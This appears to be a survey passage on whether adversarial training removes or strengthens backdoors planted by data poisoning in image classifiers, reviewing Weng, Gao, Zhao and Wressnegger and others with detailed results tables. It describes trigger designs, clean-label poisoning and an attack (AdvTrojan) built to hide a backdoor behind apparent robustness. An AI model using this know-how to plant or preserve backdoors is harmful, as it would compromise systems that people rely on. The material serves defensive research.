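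In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues measured the L∞ size of some real backdoor triggers. On CIFAR-10, a white 3 × 3 patch measured 0.67 and the WaNet warp averaged 0.172. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images, WaNet averaged 0.348. All three values are well above a perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

The guarantee that adversarial training aims for therefore does not cover these triggers. If adversarial training still removes the backdoor, it must do so through some other effect on the network. The neurons that respond to the trigger may also respond to smaller perturbations, as Mu and colleagues' results suggest. Or the network may have lost its response to the trigger simply because it was trained further, in which case training on ordinary pictures might have worked just as well.

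### The label problem

Wrong labels are also a problem for a defender who trains from scratch on poisoned data. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) analyses this case mathematically. In one example, an attacker targets a spam filter by adding a small hidden mark to spam emails and labelling them "not spam".

Suppose adding the mark is one of the changes that the training covers. The filter then has to classify ordinary spam as "spam" under every permitted change, including this one. But it also has to classify the poisoned emails, which are spam with the mark, as "not spam". It can't do both, so with enough poisoned emails the training loss stays high and the defender can reject the dataset as corrupted. If the loss becomes low, the filter resists the backdoor.

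Manoj and Blum prove this assuming that the defender has enough data, knows which set of changes the trigger comes from, and can find the classifier with the lowest adversarial loss. They note that finding that classifier may be computationally intractable. In trials on MNIST, the adversarial training loss rose with the share of poisoned images. They leave open how well this works for deep learning in general.

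The contradiction disappears when the trigger lies outside the set. A network can classify a truck as "truck" under any change of up to 8 levels and still classify a truck with a bright patch as "bird". Wei and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on poisoned data using ten-step PGD at 8/255. The attack success rate was 93.46% for a patch, compared with 95.03% after ordinary training. (They intended this as a test of an attacker who uses adversarial training to make a backdoor harder to remove, but a defender training on the same data would get the same network.)

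An attacker can plant a backdoor even when every label is correct. In the same experiment, a clean-label attack that adds stripes to pictures of the target class had a success rate of 99.50%. The stripes appeared only on that class, so they still predicted the label.

### How papers use the baseline

Papers that specify their adversarial training method generally use Mądry and colleagues' multi-step training instead of Kurakin and colleagues' one-step version. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) tests its attack against six defences, including Mądry-style training at 8/255. The defences reduced the attack's success rate but also accuracy on ordinary pictures.

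Wei and colleagues generate perturbations with five PGD steps and an L∞ budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255, and fine-tune on 5% of the training data. They mainly compare their method with six specialised removal methods, and include plain adversarial training only in an ablation study, where they replace parts of their method to see which ones matter. They also treat Mu and colleagues' procedure as equivalent to plain adversarial training, although it adds a second round of fine-tuning on unaltered images.

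Datta and colleagues give reasons for choosing adversarial training, but their table of results has no figures for it. The baseline in the table is a data augmentation technique that pastes parts of training images into one another. With one attacker on CIFAR-10, this technique reduced the attack success rate from 92.5% to 45.8%, while one of their own defences reduced it to 7.4%.

*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) reports that adversarial training, pruning and a method for detecting poisoned data were all largely ineffective against its attack on classifiers of motion-sensor readings. However, the attacker alters neither the training data nor the classifier, so the "trigger" is closer to an adversarial example than to a planted backdoor. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether adversarial training removes backdoors.

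Adversarial training is a less common baseline in work on watermarks. Lukas and colleagues include it in their benchmark of removal attacks, but *Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) instead compares its watermark removal method with retraining and with fine-pruning, which deletes neurons and then fine-tunes the network.

Recent papers on image backdoors often compare their methods with ones derived from adversarial training instead of with adversarial training itself. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares its method with eight others, including Wei and colleagues' shared adversarial unlearning. Beating a derived method is a harder test, but it doesn't show how well plain adversarial training would have done.

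### What a fair comparison requires

"Adversarial training" can mean very different procedures, so researchers have to state the attack, the number of steps, the perturbation budget with its norm and scale, and whether training starts from scratch. According to Wei and colleagues, methods that train on poisoned data cannot be compared with methods that repair a finished network, because the two kinds of defender have different resources.

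The settings should also stay the same across attacks. Mu and colleagues chose different perturbation settings for each backdoor. A defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present cannot do that, so the very low attack success rates in their paper may be lower than such a defender would get.

For a fair comparison, every method should be given the same amount of clean data, because the amount can affect how well a method works. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) examined a rival method called adversarial neuron pruning, which perturbs a network's neurons to find and delete the ones linked to a backdoor. With plenty of clean data, the perturbed network tended to predict the backdoor's target class, which revealed the backdoor. With only ten images, its predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes, and the pruning removed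 the backdoor much less well.

Plain fine-tuning on the same clean pictures is an essential control because it may remove the backdoor without any adversarial examples. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model removed backdoors within a few epochs when the model was built on a pretrained encoder. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning reduced WaNet's success rate from 99.50% to 12.80% on CIFAR-10, so most of the improvement there did not require adversarial examples. On Tiny ImageNet, it left the rate at 77.45%, compared with 5.32% for their method, so the adversarial examples seem to have mattered there. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, training them on text without triggers to measure how much they forget naturally. Gao and colleagues use random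 noise as another control.

One should also compare attack success rates at equal clean accuracy. Plain fine-tuning reduced the success rate of Mu and colleagues' patch attack to 6.53%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.67% to 85.82%. The WaNet network lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy under the same fine-tuning. It is hard to tell whether better settings would have avoided most of the loss in the first case.

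A comparison needs several types of trigger because they move the input different distances from the original. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* tests six attacks, including patches, blended images and warps. For language models, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses word, sentence and paragraph triggers. The training data can also affect which method does better. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) planted the same eight backdoors in two experiments with different datasets, and adversarial training outperformed the competing method in only one.

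### How poor tuning flatters a new method

*Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives unusually detailed results for a competing method, REFIT. The paper's own method, WILD, fine-tunes a network on pictures with random rectangles blotted out, and pushes its internal signals for these pictures towards those for the originals. REFIT is a form of fine-tuning that depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The table shows results for both methods on a square watermark on CIFAR-10. Before removal, the watermarked network had a clean accuracy of 91.31% and a watermark accuracy of 99.38%. The WILD results are for the version that measures the distance between signals by cross-entropy.

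| Method | Clean accuracy, 10% of data | Watermark accuracy, 10% of data | Clean accuracy, 20% of data | Watermark accuracy, 20% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFIT, learning rate 0.001 | 89.27% | 1.71% | 90.60% | 96.36% |
| REFIT, learning rate 0.003 | 89.41% | 3.66% | 89.11% | 37.27% |
| REFIT, learning rate 0.005 | 88.61% | 12.74% | 87.02% | 3.81% |
| WILD | 90.31% | 97.42% | 89.44% | 6.64% |

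If Liu and colleagues had used 20% of the training data and tried REFIT only at 0.001, REFIT would have looked useless and WILD excellent. At 0.005 with the same amount of data, REFIT removes slightly more of the watermark than WILD, though its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower. With 10% of the data, REFIT at 0.001 removes almost the whole watermark, while WILD removes almost none.

Adversarial training has even more settings to get wrong. If the perturbation budget is too small, training may barely affect the network's response to a large trigger, and if it is too large, clean accuracy suffers. If the adversarial examples are generated in one step, the network may learn to mask its gradients instead of becoming robust. Each of these mistakes makes the new method look better by comparison.

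Tuning can also favour the older method unfairly. By default, BackdoorBench chooses the threshold for adversarial neuron pruning by trying values on the test data, which a real defender could not do. Wei and colleagues instead used a fixed threshold of 0.4 because they found it worked better than the recommended 0.2.

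## Weng's experiment: adversarial training on poisoned data strengthened the backdoor

Adversarial training can make a backdoor attack more likely to succeed, so it is not a safe precaution for someone training on data from an untrusted source. In experiments that Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (NeurIPS 2020), an attack that mostly failed against ordinary training often succeeded against adversarial training.

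### Two networks, one poisoned dataset

For each of three datasets, Weng and his colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same poisoned data, one with ordinary training and the other with PGD adversarial training. They used a simple convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The PGD settings were based on those of Mądry and colleagues. For MNIST, PGD took ten steps with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it took five steps with a budget of 8 on a 0–255 scale.

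The trigger was a small patch in the bottom-right corner, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet's larger pictures. The attack was clean-label, meaning the patch was added only to pictures from the target class, which kept their correct labels. The stated poisoning rate was 5%. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 pictures, or half of the target class, which a NeurIPS reviewer called "not very realistic". On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, half of one class is only 0.05% of the training set.

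Turner and colleagues had strengthened this kind of attack by perturbing the poisoned images before adding the patch. Weng and colleagues skipped this step because it might have interfered with the adversarial training.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
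| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD on all three datasets, as intended, but it also raised the backdoor's attack success rate on all of them. Attack success rose most on ImageNet, where the backdoor had almost completely failed under ordinary training.

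Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison under other conditions. In a network with twice as many filters in each layer, adversarial training raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 52.6% to 99.8%. With an L2 budget instead of an L∞ one, it raised the rate from 64.1% to 99.9%. Training on one-step FGSM examples had a smaller effect, raising the rate to 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 18.8% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 rate stayed at 100% when they doubled the L∞ budget to 16 and used ten steps, although Gao and colleagues later found that a budget of that size can reverse the effect.

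One of Weng and colleagues' results shows that a network can become much easier to backdoor without gaining any adversarial robustness. They tried feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth the network's internal signals. Used without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, these layers raised the attack success rate from 64.1% to 99.6% but left accuracy under PGD at 0%. This result doesn't fit well with their description of the pattern as a trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness.

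### Weaker triggers and certified training

The attack also worked with smaller patches and fewer poisoned pictures. The table gives attack success rates for several variants, each differing from the original attack in one respect.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch, 5% poisoned | 64.1% | 99.9% | 3.9% | 65.4% |
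| Patch of 1 × 1 (CIFAR-10) or 7 × 7 (ImageNet) | 31.1% | 69.8% | 3.7% | 18.2% |
| 1% poisoned | 15.2% | 88.9% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Patch in a random corner | 31.4% | 95.1% | 3.4% | 63.5% |
| Overlaid "watermark" image | 84.2% | 90.9% | 13.4% | 46.8% |
| Blue channel set to zero in a small region | 33.5% | 72.4% | 1.1% | 16.4% |

The "watermark" here is a visible trigger, unrelated to ownership. The result for 1% poisoning matters most in practice because it addresses part of the reviewer's objection. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 pictures, a tenth of the target class. The attack succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. On MNIST, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 12.2% of the time after ordinary training and 57% after adversarial training.

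PGD only estimates the worst permitted change, and a weakness in that estimate might have let the backdoor in. Weng and colleagues therefore also tried interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the range of values each neuron could take under every change within the budget. They trained the network to give the correct class the highest score across the whole range. When this succeeds for a picture, it proves that no permitted change can alter the answer.

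IBP also raised the attack success rate, from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the attack already succeeded 99.9% of the time against ordinary training at 5% poisoning, so Weng and colleagues reduced the poisoning to 0.5%. IBP then raised the rate from 81.8% to 100%, though the IBP network had a clean accuracy of only 50.8%. These runs used the network designs from the original IBP work, and their starting success rates were far higher than those in the main experiment. There, the attack succeeded only 15.2% of the time against an ordinarily trained ResNet-32, even with twice as many poisoned pictures, so the choice of network can evidently matter as much as the training method.

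### A patch as a robust feature

To explain the effect, Weng and colleagues drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the network's answer. The adversarially trained ImageNet network depended more on large shapes that a person would recognise. They concluded that robust networks rely on features that survive perturbation, such as a patch.

The idea builds on the distinction that Ilyas and colleagues draw between fragile and robust patterns. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let $g(x)$ be some measurement of the picture. The measurement is useful if $y\,g(x)$ is positive on average. It is robustly useful if

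$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in B(x)} y\, g(x')\Big] > 0$$

so that it still points to the correct class on average after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every picture.

A patch passes this test easily. Let $g$ add up the 27 colour values in a 3 × 3 corner, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch that raises each value by 1 raises the total by 27. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lower each value by about 0.031 and the total by about 0.85, which is 3% of the patch's effect. The same attacker could completely reverse a faint texture that makes birds differ from other pictures by 0.02 per pixel. Adversarial training therefore removes many of the fragile patterns that an ordinary network would use to recognise birds, but leaves the patch almost untouched.

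The blue-channel trigger is harder to explain this way. It sets the blue values in a small region to zero, which Weng and colleagues describe as a non-robust, pixel-level feature. Adversarial training raised its success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10, which shouldn't have happened if robust networks mainly learn patterns that look meaningful to people. The result is easier to reconcile with the mathematical definition, because setting a bright blue value to zero changes it by far more than 8 levels, even if the change is inconspicuous to a person. The explanation therefore seems to need the mathematical sense of "robust", although the two senses often coincide.

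The reviewers accepted the effect more readily than the explanation for it. One wrote that the trade-off was clearly real. Another objected that the explanation rested on a single example image, and was still unsatisfied after the authors replied.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) test this more directly in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks normally on poisoned data, then attacked the poisoned pictures with perturbations of at most 2/255. Pictures with a patch mostly kept the attacker's label, while pictures with a blended image or a warp usually lost it. By this measure, the patch is a robust feature and the other two triggers are fragile. If Weng and colleagues are right, adversarial training should preserve the patch backdoor and weaken the others.

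After adversarial training at 8/255, the patch had an attack success rate of 100%, compared with 3.37% for the blended image and 3.61% for WaNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the rates were 99.87% for the patch and 3.26% for a blended noise pattern. These results support the robust-features explanation but limit its scope, since adversarial training removed some backdoors almost entirely.

The size of a trigger also doesn't fully predict whether a backdoor survives. At an opacity of 0.1, the blended image could exceed the perturbation budget threefold, yet the backdoor still failed. The perturbations added during training don't have to erase a trigger completely to stop it working. The poisoning rate matters too. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training coped better, even with patches, when few images carried them.

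### The part played by correct labels

The main experiment used a clean-label attack, which had plenty of room to improve because such attacks are weak unless the poisoned pictures are hard to recognise. Adversarial training makes every picture harder to recognise, including the poisoned ones, and so strengthens the attack. Weng and colleagues note that its perturbations resemble those of Turner and colleagues, though the latter stay fixed during training and do not make the network robust.

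Adversarial training has much less room to strengthen a dirty-label backdoor, since a patch often succeeds nearly every time after ordinary training. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) planted dirty-label backdoors in networks trained with PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5. They used four types of trigger on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The attack success rate averaged 67.8% on the robust networks and 75.9% on ordinary ones. This confirms that robust networks can have backdoors, but here adversarial training slightly weakened them.

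The average hides large differences between triggers. Two small squares in opposite corners worked almost every time on both kinds of network, with only 1% of the pictures poisoned. A fixed pattern too faint to see succeeded 99.0% of the time on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 21.1% on the robust one, even though the attacker had poisoned a number of pictures equal to 30% of the dataset. (About ten points of that 21.1% may not reflect the backdoor, because the test included pictures that already belonged to the target class.) As in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, strong triggers survived adversarial training and a faint one largely did not.

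In Manoj and Blum's MNIST trials, adversarial training protected almost completely against dirty-label poisoning. After ordinary training, the backdoor worked every time at poisoning rates of 5% and above. After PGD training, it worked at most 5% of the time. This fits their theory if the training covered the trigger, but the theory relies on the poisoned examples being mislabelled, which they aren't in a clean-label attack.

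These results support a narrower claim than a general trade-off. NeurIPS's published meta-review recommended the claim that robust networks use different features from ordinary networks, and are therefore more likely to learn triggers that appear consistently with the correct class. This describes the main experiment accurately without implying that every backdoor gets stronger.

### Finding poisoned pictures and unlearning triggers

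Weng and colleagues also asked whether other backdoor defences still work when combined with adversarial training. They tested two methods that use a trained network's internal activations to find poisoned pictures. Spectral signatures removes the pictures in a class whose activations lie furthest from the average. Activation clustering divides the pictures in a class into two groups and removes the more suspicious one.

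Weng and colleagues measured what share of the pictures removed by two defences, spectral signatures and activation clustering, were actually poisoned. With dirty labels and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the shares were 81.6% for spectral signatures and 100% for activation clustering. With clean labels and adversarial training, they were 50.1% and 48.2%. Half of the target class was poisoned in that second test, so removing pictures at random would have given about 50%. When a tenth of the class was poisoned, the shares were 10.6% and 9.59%, again no better than chance. Retraining without the removed pictures left the attack success rate above 97%.

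The comparison changes the labels and the training method at the same time. Clean-label poison should be harder to find whatever the training method, because the poisoned pictures belong to the class they are labelled as. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require results for clean labels with ordinary training, or for dirty labels with adversarial training. The two methods also failed in the dirty-label arm at a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, where they scored 2.4% and 5.58%, compared with about 5% expected from random removal.

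Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from a trained network, appeared to benefit from adversarial training. It fine-tunes the network on pictures that carry the possible trigger it has found, so that the network stops associating that trigger with the target class. The table shows attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Trigger | Dirty labels, ordinary training | Clean labels, adversarial training |
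|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 100% → 0.1% | 99.9% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Complex overlay | 99.7% → 39.3% | 92.7% → 1.2% |
| ImageNet | Patch | 98.1% → 2.3% | 65.4% → 1.1% |
| ImageNet | Complex overlay | 96.3% → 39.8% | 49.7% → 4.0% |

Neural Cleanse dealt with the simple patch in every case. It could reconstruct the complex overlay at least roughly from the adversarially trained ImageNet network, but not from the ordinary one. This would make sense if robust networks' gradients follow recognisable shapes, since the reconstruction uses those gradients. But the labels also differ between these two columns, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement is due to adversarial training. Perhaps clean-label backdoors are easier to unlearn.

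Soremekun and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse fails to detect backdoors in robust networks, because it looks for a small change that sends most pictures to one class, and robust networks are trained to resist small changes. This is in tension with the more favourable finding of Weng and colleagues, but both may be true, because Weng and colleagues measured how well the method repaired a network rather than whether it detected a backdoor.

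Soremekun and colleagues' detection method uses the robust features. It starts from random pictures and changes them until the network classifies them with high confidence as a given class. For the class "horse" in a backdoored robust network, some of the resulting pictures resembled horses and others contained the trigger. The method groups these pictures by their activations and checks for an unexpected extra group. It detected 11 of 12 backdoored robust networks and flagged none of the clean ones, but it did not work on an ordinary network.

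An attacker can also use a network's robustness to help hide a backdoor. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called AdvTrojan. The compromised network classifies a picture correctly if it has only the trigger or only an adversarial perturbation, but misclassifies a picture that has both. The attacker adds triggered pictures to adversarial training and labels them with the predictions of an ordinary, vulnerable network, so that the victim network copies that vulnerability whenever the trigger is present. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time in most of the experiments. A buyer who tested such a network with PGD on ordinary pictures would find it robust.

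## Gao's experiment: the type and size of the perturbation decide the outcome

Weng and colleagues perturbed pictures only by changing their colour values, usually by up to 8 levels, and most of their triggers were patches. Gao and colleagues suspected that the harmful effect of adversarial training depended on these choices. They varied the type of perturbation, its size and the trigger, and found that adversarial training can remove patch backdoors almost completely if it moves pixels instead of recolouring them. They released a preprint in 2022 and, in 2023, a journal version with more backdoors and some different settings.

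For the journal version, they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with six kinds of backdoor. Three use patch triggers: a 3 × 3 checkerboard on correctly labelled pictures, Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, and the Trojan attack, whose patch is computed from a network's neurons. The other three cover the whole picture: a Hello Kitty image blended in at 10%, the WaNet warp, and a pattern of sinusoidal stripes. They poisoned 0.5% of the training set for the checkerboard and label-consistent attacks, 1% for the Trojan and stripe attacks, and 5% for the Hello Kitty and WaNet attacks.

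Gao's experiment tested each backdoor against three kinds of adversarial training: L∞ with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, L2 with budgets from 64/255 to 512/255, and spatial with budgets from 0.025 to 0.1. The spatial budgets measure movement.

### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

Spatial adversarial training also looks for the change that raises the loss most, but the permitted changes are small distortions of the picture:

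$$\max_{\|w-\gamma\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x,w)),\, y\big)$$

Here $w$ holds the coordinates in the original picture from which the transformation $T$ takes each pixel's colour. Setting $w$ to γ leaves the picture unchanged, so ε limits how far any pixel can move horizontally or vertically. If a position falls between pixels, $T$ mixes the neighbouring colours. The full objective also has a term that discourages large or ragged movements.

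Image-warping software commonly uses positions that run from −1 to 1 across the picture. On that scale, a budget of 0.025 allows a shift of 0.4 of a pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. This shift barely changes a patch of sky, but in a checkerboard it can make a black pixel next to a white one 40% white, a change of 102 levels. L∞ training at 8/255 changes each pixel by at most 8 levels.

Gao and colleagues show pictures of spatially altered examples with badly distorted patches, and conjecture that the method works because of this distortion. A blended image would be distorted less. The sharpest edge in a cartoon blended in at 10% is a step of about 25 brightness levels, so moving it by 0.4 of a pixel changes the trigger by only about 10 levels.

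### Patches and whole-image triggers

The results on CIFAR-10 divide largely along these lines.

| Trigger | L∞ training | Spatial training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 checkerboard | 100% success at 12/255, near 0% at 16/255 | Near 0% at 0.025 |
| Hello Kitty at 10% | Near 0% at 4/255 | Still effective at 0.1 |
| Sinusoidal stripes | Near 0% at 12/255 | Still effective |
| WaNet | Removed easily | Removed easily |

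For the checkerboard, L∞ training at first strengthened the backdoor, as Weng and colleagues had found. The attack success rate rose with the budget and was still 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 80%. At 16/255 the backdoor almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Spatial training at its smallest budget also almost removed the backdoor, with a clean accuracy of about 85%. It also worked against the label-consistent and Trojan attacks.

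Spatial training with a budget of 0.025 or 0.05 was enough to counter correctly labelled poison at a range of poisoning rates. Mislabelled poison required a larger budget, and 0.075 worked in most cases but failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues argue that few attackers could tamper with that much of a training set. They also varied the patch size from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5, and a budget of 0.05 greatly reduced the attack's success rate.

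L∞ training at 4/255 or L2 training at 128/255 nearly eliminated the Hello Kitty backdoor. In the preprint, spatial training lowered the backdoor's success rate only to about 80%. The stripes were harder to remove, and the L∞ budget that worked against them left a clean accuracy of about 78%. The Hello Kitty backdoor was also harder to remove when the trigger was more opaque. L∞ training at 8/255 almost removed it at opacities up to 15%, but at 20% opacity the training only reduced the success rate.

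The same division between patches and whole-image triggers appeared on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Zhao and Wressnegger provide an independent check with more attacks. After ordinary L∞ adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the Trojan and label-consistent backdoors still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, while SSBA, which hides a faint, different trigger in each picture, succeeded 7.57% of the time.

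Gao and colleagues call Weng and colleagues' finding incomplete, which seems fair. They reproduced the strengthening effect for patches under moderate L∞ budgets, the case Weng and colleagues mainly studied.

The two groups got different results in one setting. Weng and colleagues' patch still succeeded every time at an L∞ budget of 16, but they had poisoned ten times as many pictures. That may explain the difference, because patches survive adversarial training better when more pictures carry them.

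The division by shape isn't perfect either. L∞ training slightly strengthened one of Weng and colleagues' triggers that was an overlaid image. The results for stronger blends suggest that how visible a trigger is probably matters, as well as how much of the picture it covers.

### Random noise as a control

Perturbing pictures at random takes much less computation than searching for the worst perturbation, so Gao and colleagues tested whether random noise would be enough. In the journal version, L∞ adversarial training at 4/255 and training with random noise of ±16/255 both gave a clean accuracy of about 87% on data with the Hello Kitty backdoor. The attack success rate was under 5% after adversarial training and 30.96% after training with noise.

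The preprint has a similar comparison, with Gaussian noise for the blended trigger and random distortions for the patch. In the table, σ is the amount of randomness.

| Backdoor | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Hello Kitty | L∞ adversarial, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Hello Kitty | Random noise, σ = 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
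| Hello Kitty | Random noise, σ = 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Patch | Spatial adversarial, 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch | Random distortion, σ = 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Patch | Random distortion, σ = 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |

At matched clean accuracy, adversarial perturbations reduce the success rate of both triggers far more than random ones do. This is good evidence that searching for the worst case helps beyond simply disturbing the images. How much it helps is less certain, because two kinds of noise with about the same clean accuracy left success rates of 31% and 57%. Random distortion also brought the patch trigger's success rate below 10% with a further loss of less than four points of clean accuracy, which might suit a defender with little computing power.

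Gao and colleagues also compared spatial training with two common forms of data augmentation. Mixup averages pairs of pictures and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and adjusts the label. Both weakened the checkerboard attack when the poison had correct labels, but neither did well against dirty-label poison.

A little randomness does help clean accuracy. They tried replacing the adversarial perturbation $u$ with a mixture of $u$ and a random perturbation $v$:

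$$x' = x + \beta u + (1-\beta)v$$

With β = 0.9, clean accuracy rose by one or two points and the attack success rate barely changed. With β = 0.6, the defence stopped working in most cases.

### Combining the two kinds of training

A defender doesn't know whether the trigger is a patch or covers the whole picture. Gao and colleagues therefore propose composite adversarial training, which applies both perturbations to every picture. For each batch, the journal version proceeds as follows:

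1. Find the distortion $w^*$ that raises the loss most, within a spatial budget of 0.05.
2. Mix it with a random distortion, giving the adversarial one a weight of β = 0.8, and use the mixture to warp the picture $x$ into $x'$.
3. Starting from $x'$, find the change in colour values that raises the loss most, within an L∞ budget of 4/255.
4. Mix this change with random noise in the same proportions and add it to $x'$, giving $x''$.
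5. Update the weights to reduce the loss on $x''$ with the label from the dataset.

The order matters because the second search can adjust to the result of the first. In the journal version, this training greatly reduced the success rate of the stripe attack and brought that of every other attack below 10%.

The preprint used smaller budgets, 0.025 and 2/255, and no random mixing. It compared the composite method with four others on seven backdoors: three patches, the label-consistent attack, two blended images and WaNet. Two of these methods, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, repair a finished network using clean data. Distillation trains the network to match the internal signals of a fine-tuned copy. The other two work during training, as composite training does. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of any one picture, and anti-backdoor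 learning makes the network unlearn pictures that it learned suspiciously fast.

| Method | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.41% | 97.24% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.17% | 79.00% | 99.92% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20% | 7.77% | 18.62% |
| Differentially private training | 70.74% | 75.51% | 99.92% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48% | 61.16% | 98.83% |
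| Composite adversarial training | 81.60% | 2.44% | 5.48% |

Composite training was the most reliable of the five, but it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 13 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points, from 75.89% to 56.18%, and a blended noise pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a defender with some trustworthy data might reasonably prefer distillation, which kept 6.6 points more accuracy.

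Gao's experiment probably understates how well anti-backdoor learning works. The 3 × 3 patch attack succeeded 94.28% of the time against this defence there, but 0.37% of the time in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests. Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of the pictures for that attack, while Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10%. Zhao and Wressnegger show that a network learns poisoned pictures noticeably faster than clean ones when 10% are poisoned, but not when 1% are, so at 1% the method has little basis for telling them apart.

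Composite training has the opposite weakness. It reduced the success rate considerably but did not remove the backdoor when Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of the data with the checkerboard.

Gao and colleagues also tried other pairings in the preprint. Combining spatial perturbations with either L2 or perceptual ones worked about as well as combining them with L∞. Perceptual perturbations are limited by how much they change a network's internal activations, a rough stand-in for human vision. L∞ with perceptual perturbations failed against the checkerboard and label-consistent attacks, so the spatial perturbations seem to provide the defence against patches.

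### Training on simulated poisoning

Another approach makes the perturbations resemble poisoning. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) mainly addresses targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. The attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled training pictures so that a network trained on them misclassifies one particular picture.

Their defence carries out such an attack on every batch. It randomly assigns about three quarters of the pictures to play the poison and the rest to play the targets. It then picks a wrong label for the targets, namely the commonest label among the poison pictures, and perturbs the poison pictures for five steps. In the main version, each step reduces

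$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

where $g_t$ is the weight gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the targets, and $g_p$ is the gradient from the poison pictures with their own labels. If the two point the same way, training on the poison also teaches the wrong label. This technique is called gradient matching. Finally, the network trains on all the pictures with their original labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison.

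Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence where possible, and ran 20 trials per attack. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against an undefended network and in none against a defended one. The defence lowered clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32%. It also reduced the success rate of MetaPoison, another targeted attack, from 69.5% to 10%. In a test where only the last layer could be retrained, the attack success rate was 10% with their defence and 5% with PGD adversarial training at a budget of 8, while clean accuracy was 88.64% and 77.80% respectively. With 20 trials, the gap between 5% and 10% is a single success, so the difference in accuracy is the more reliable result.

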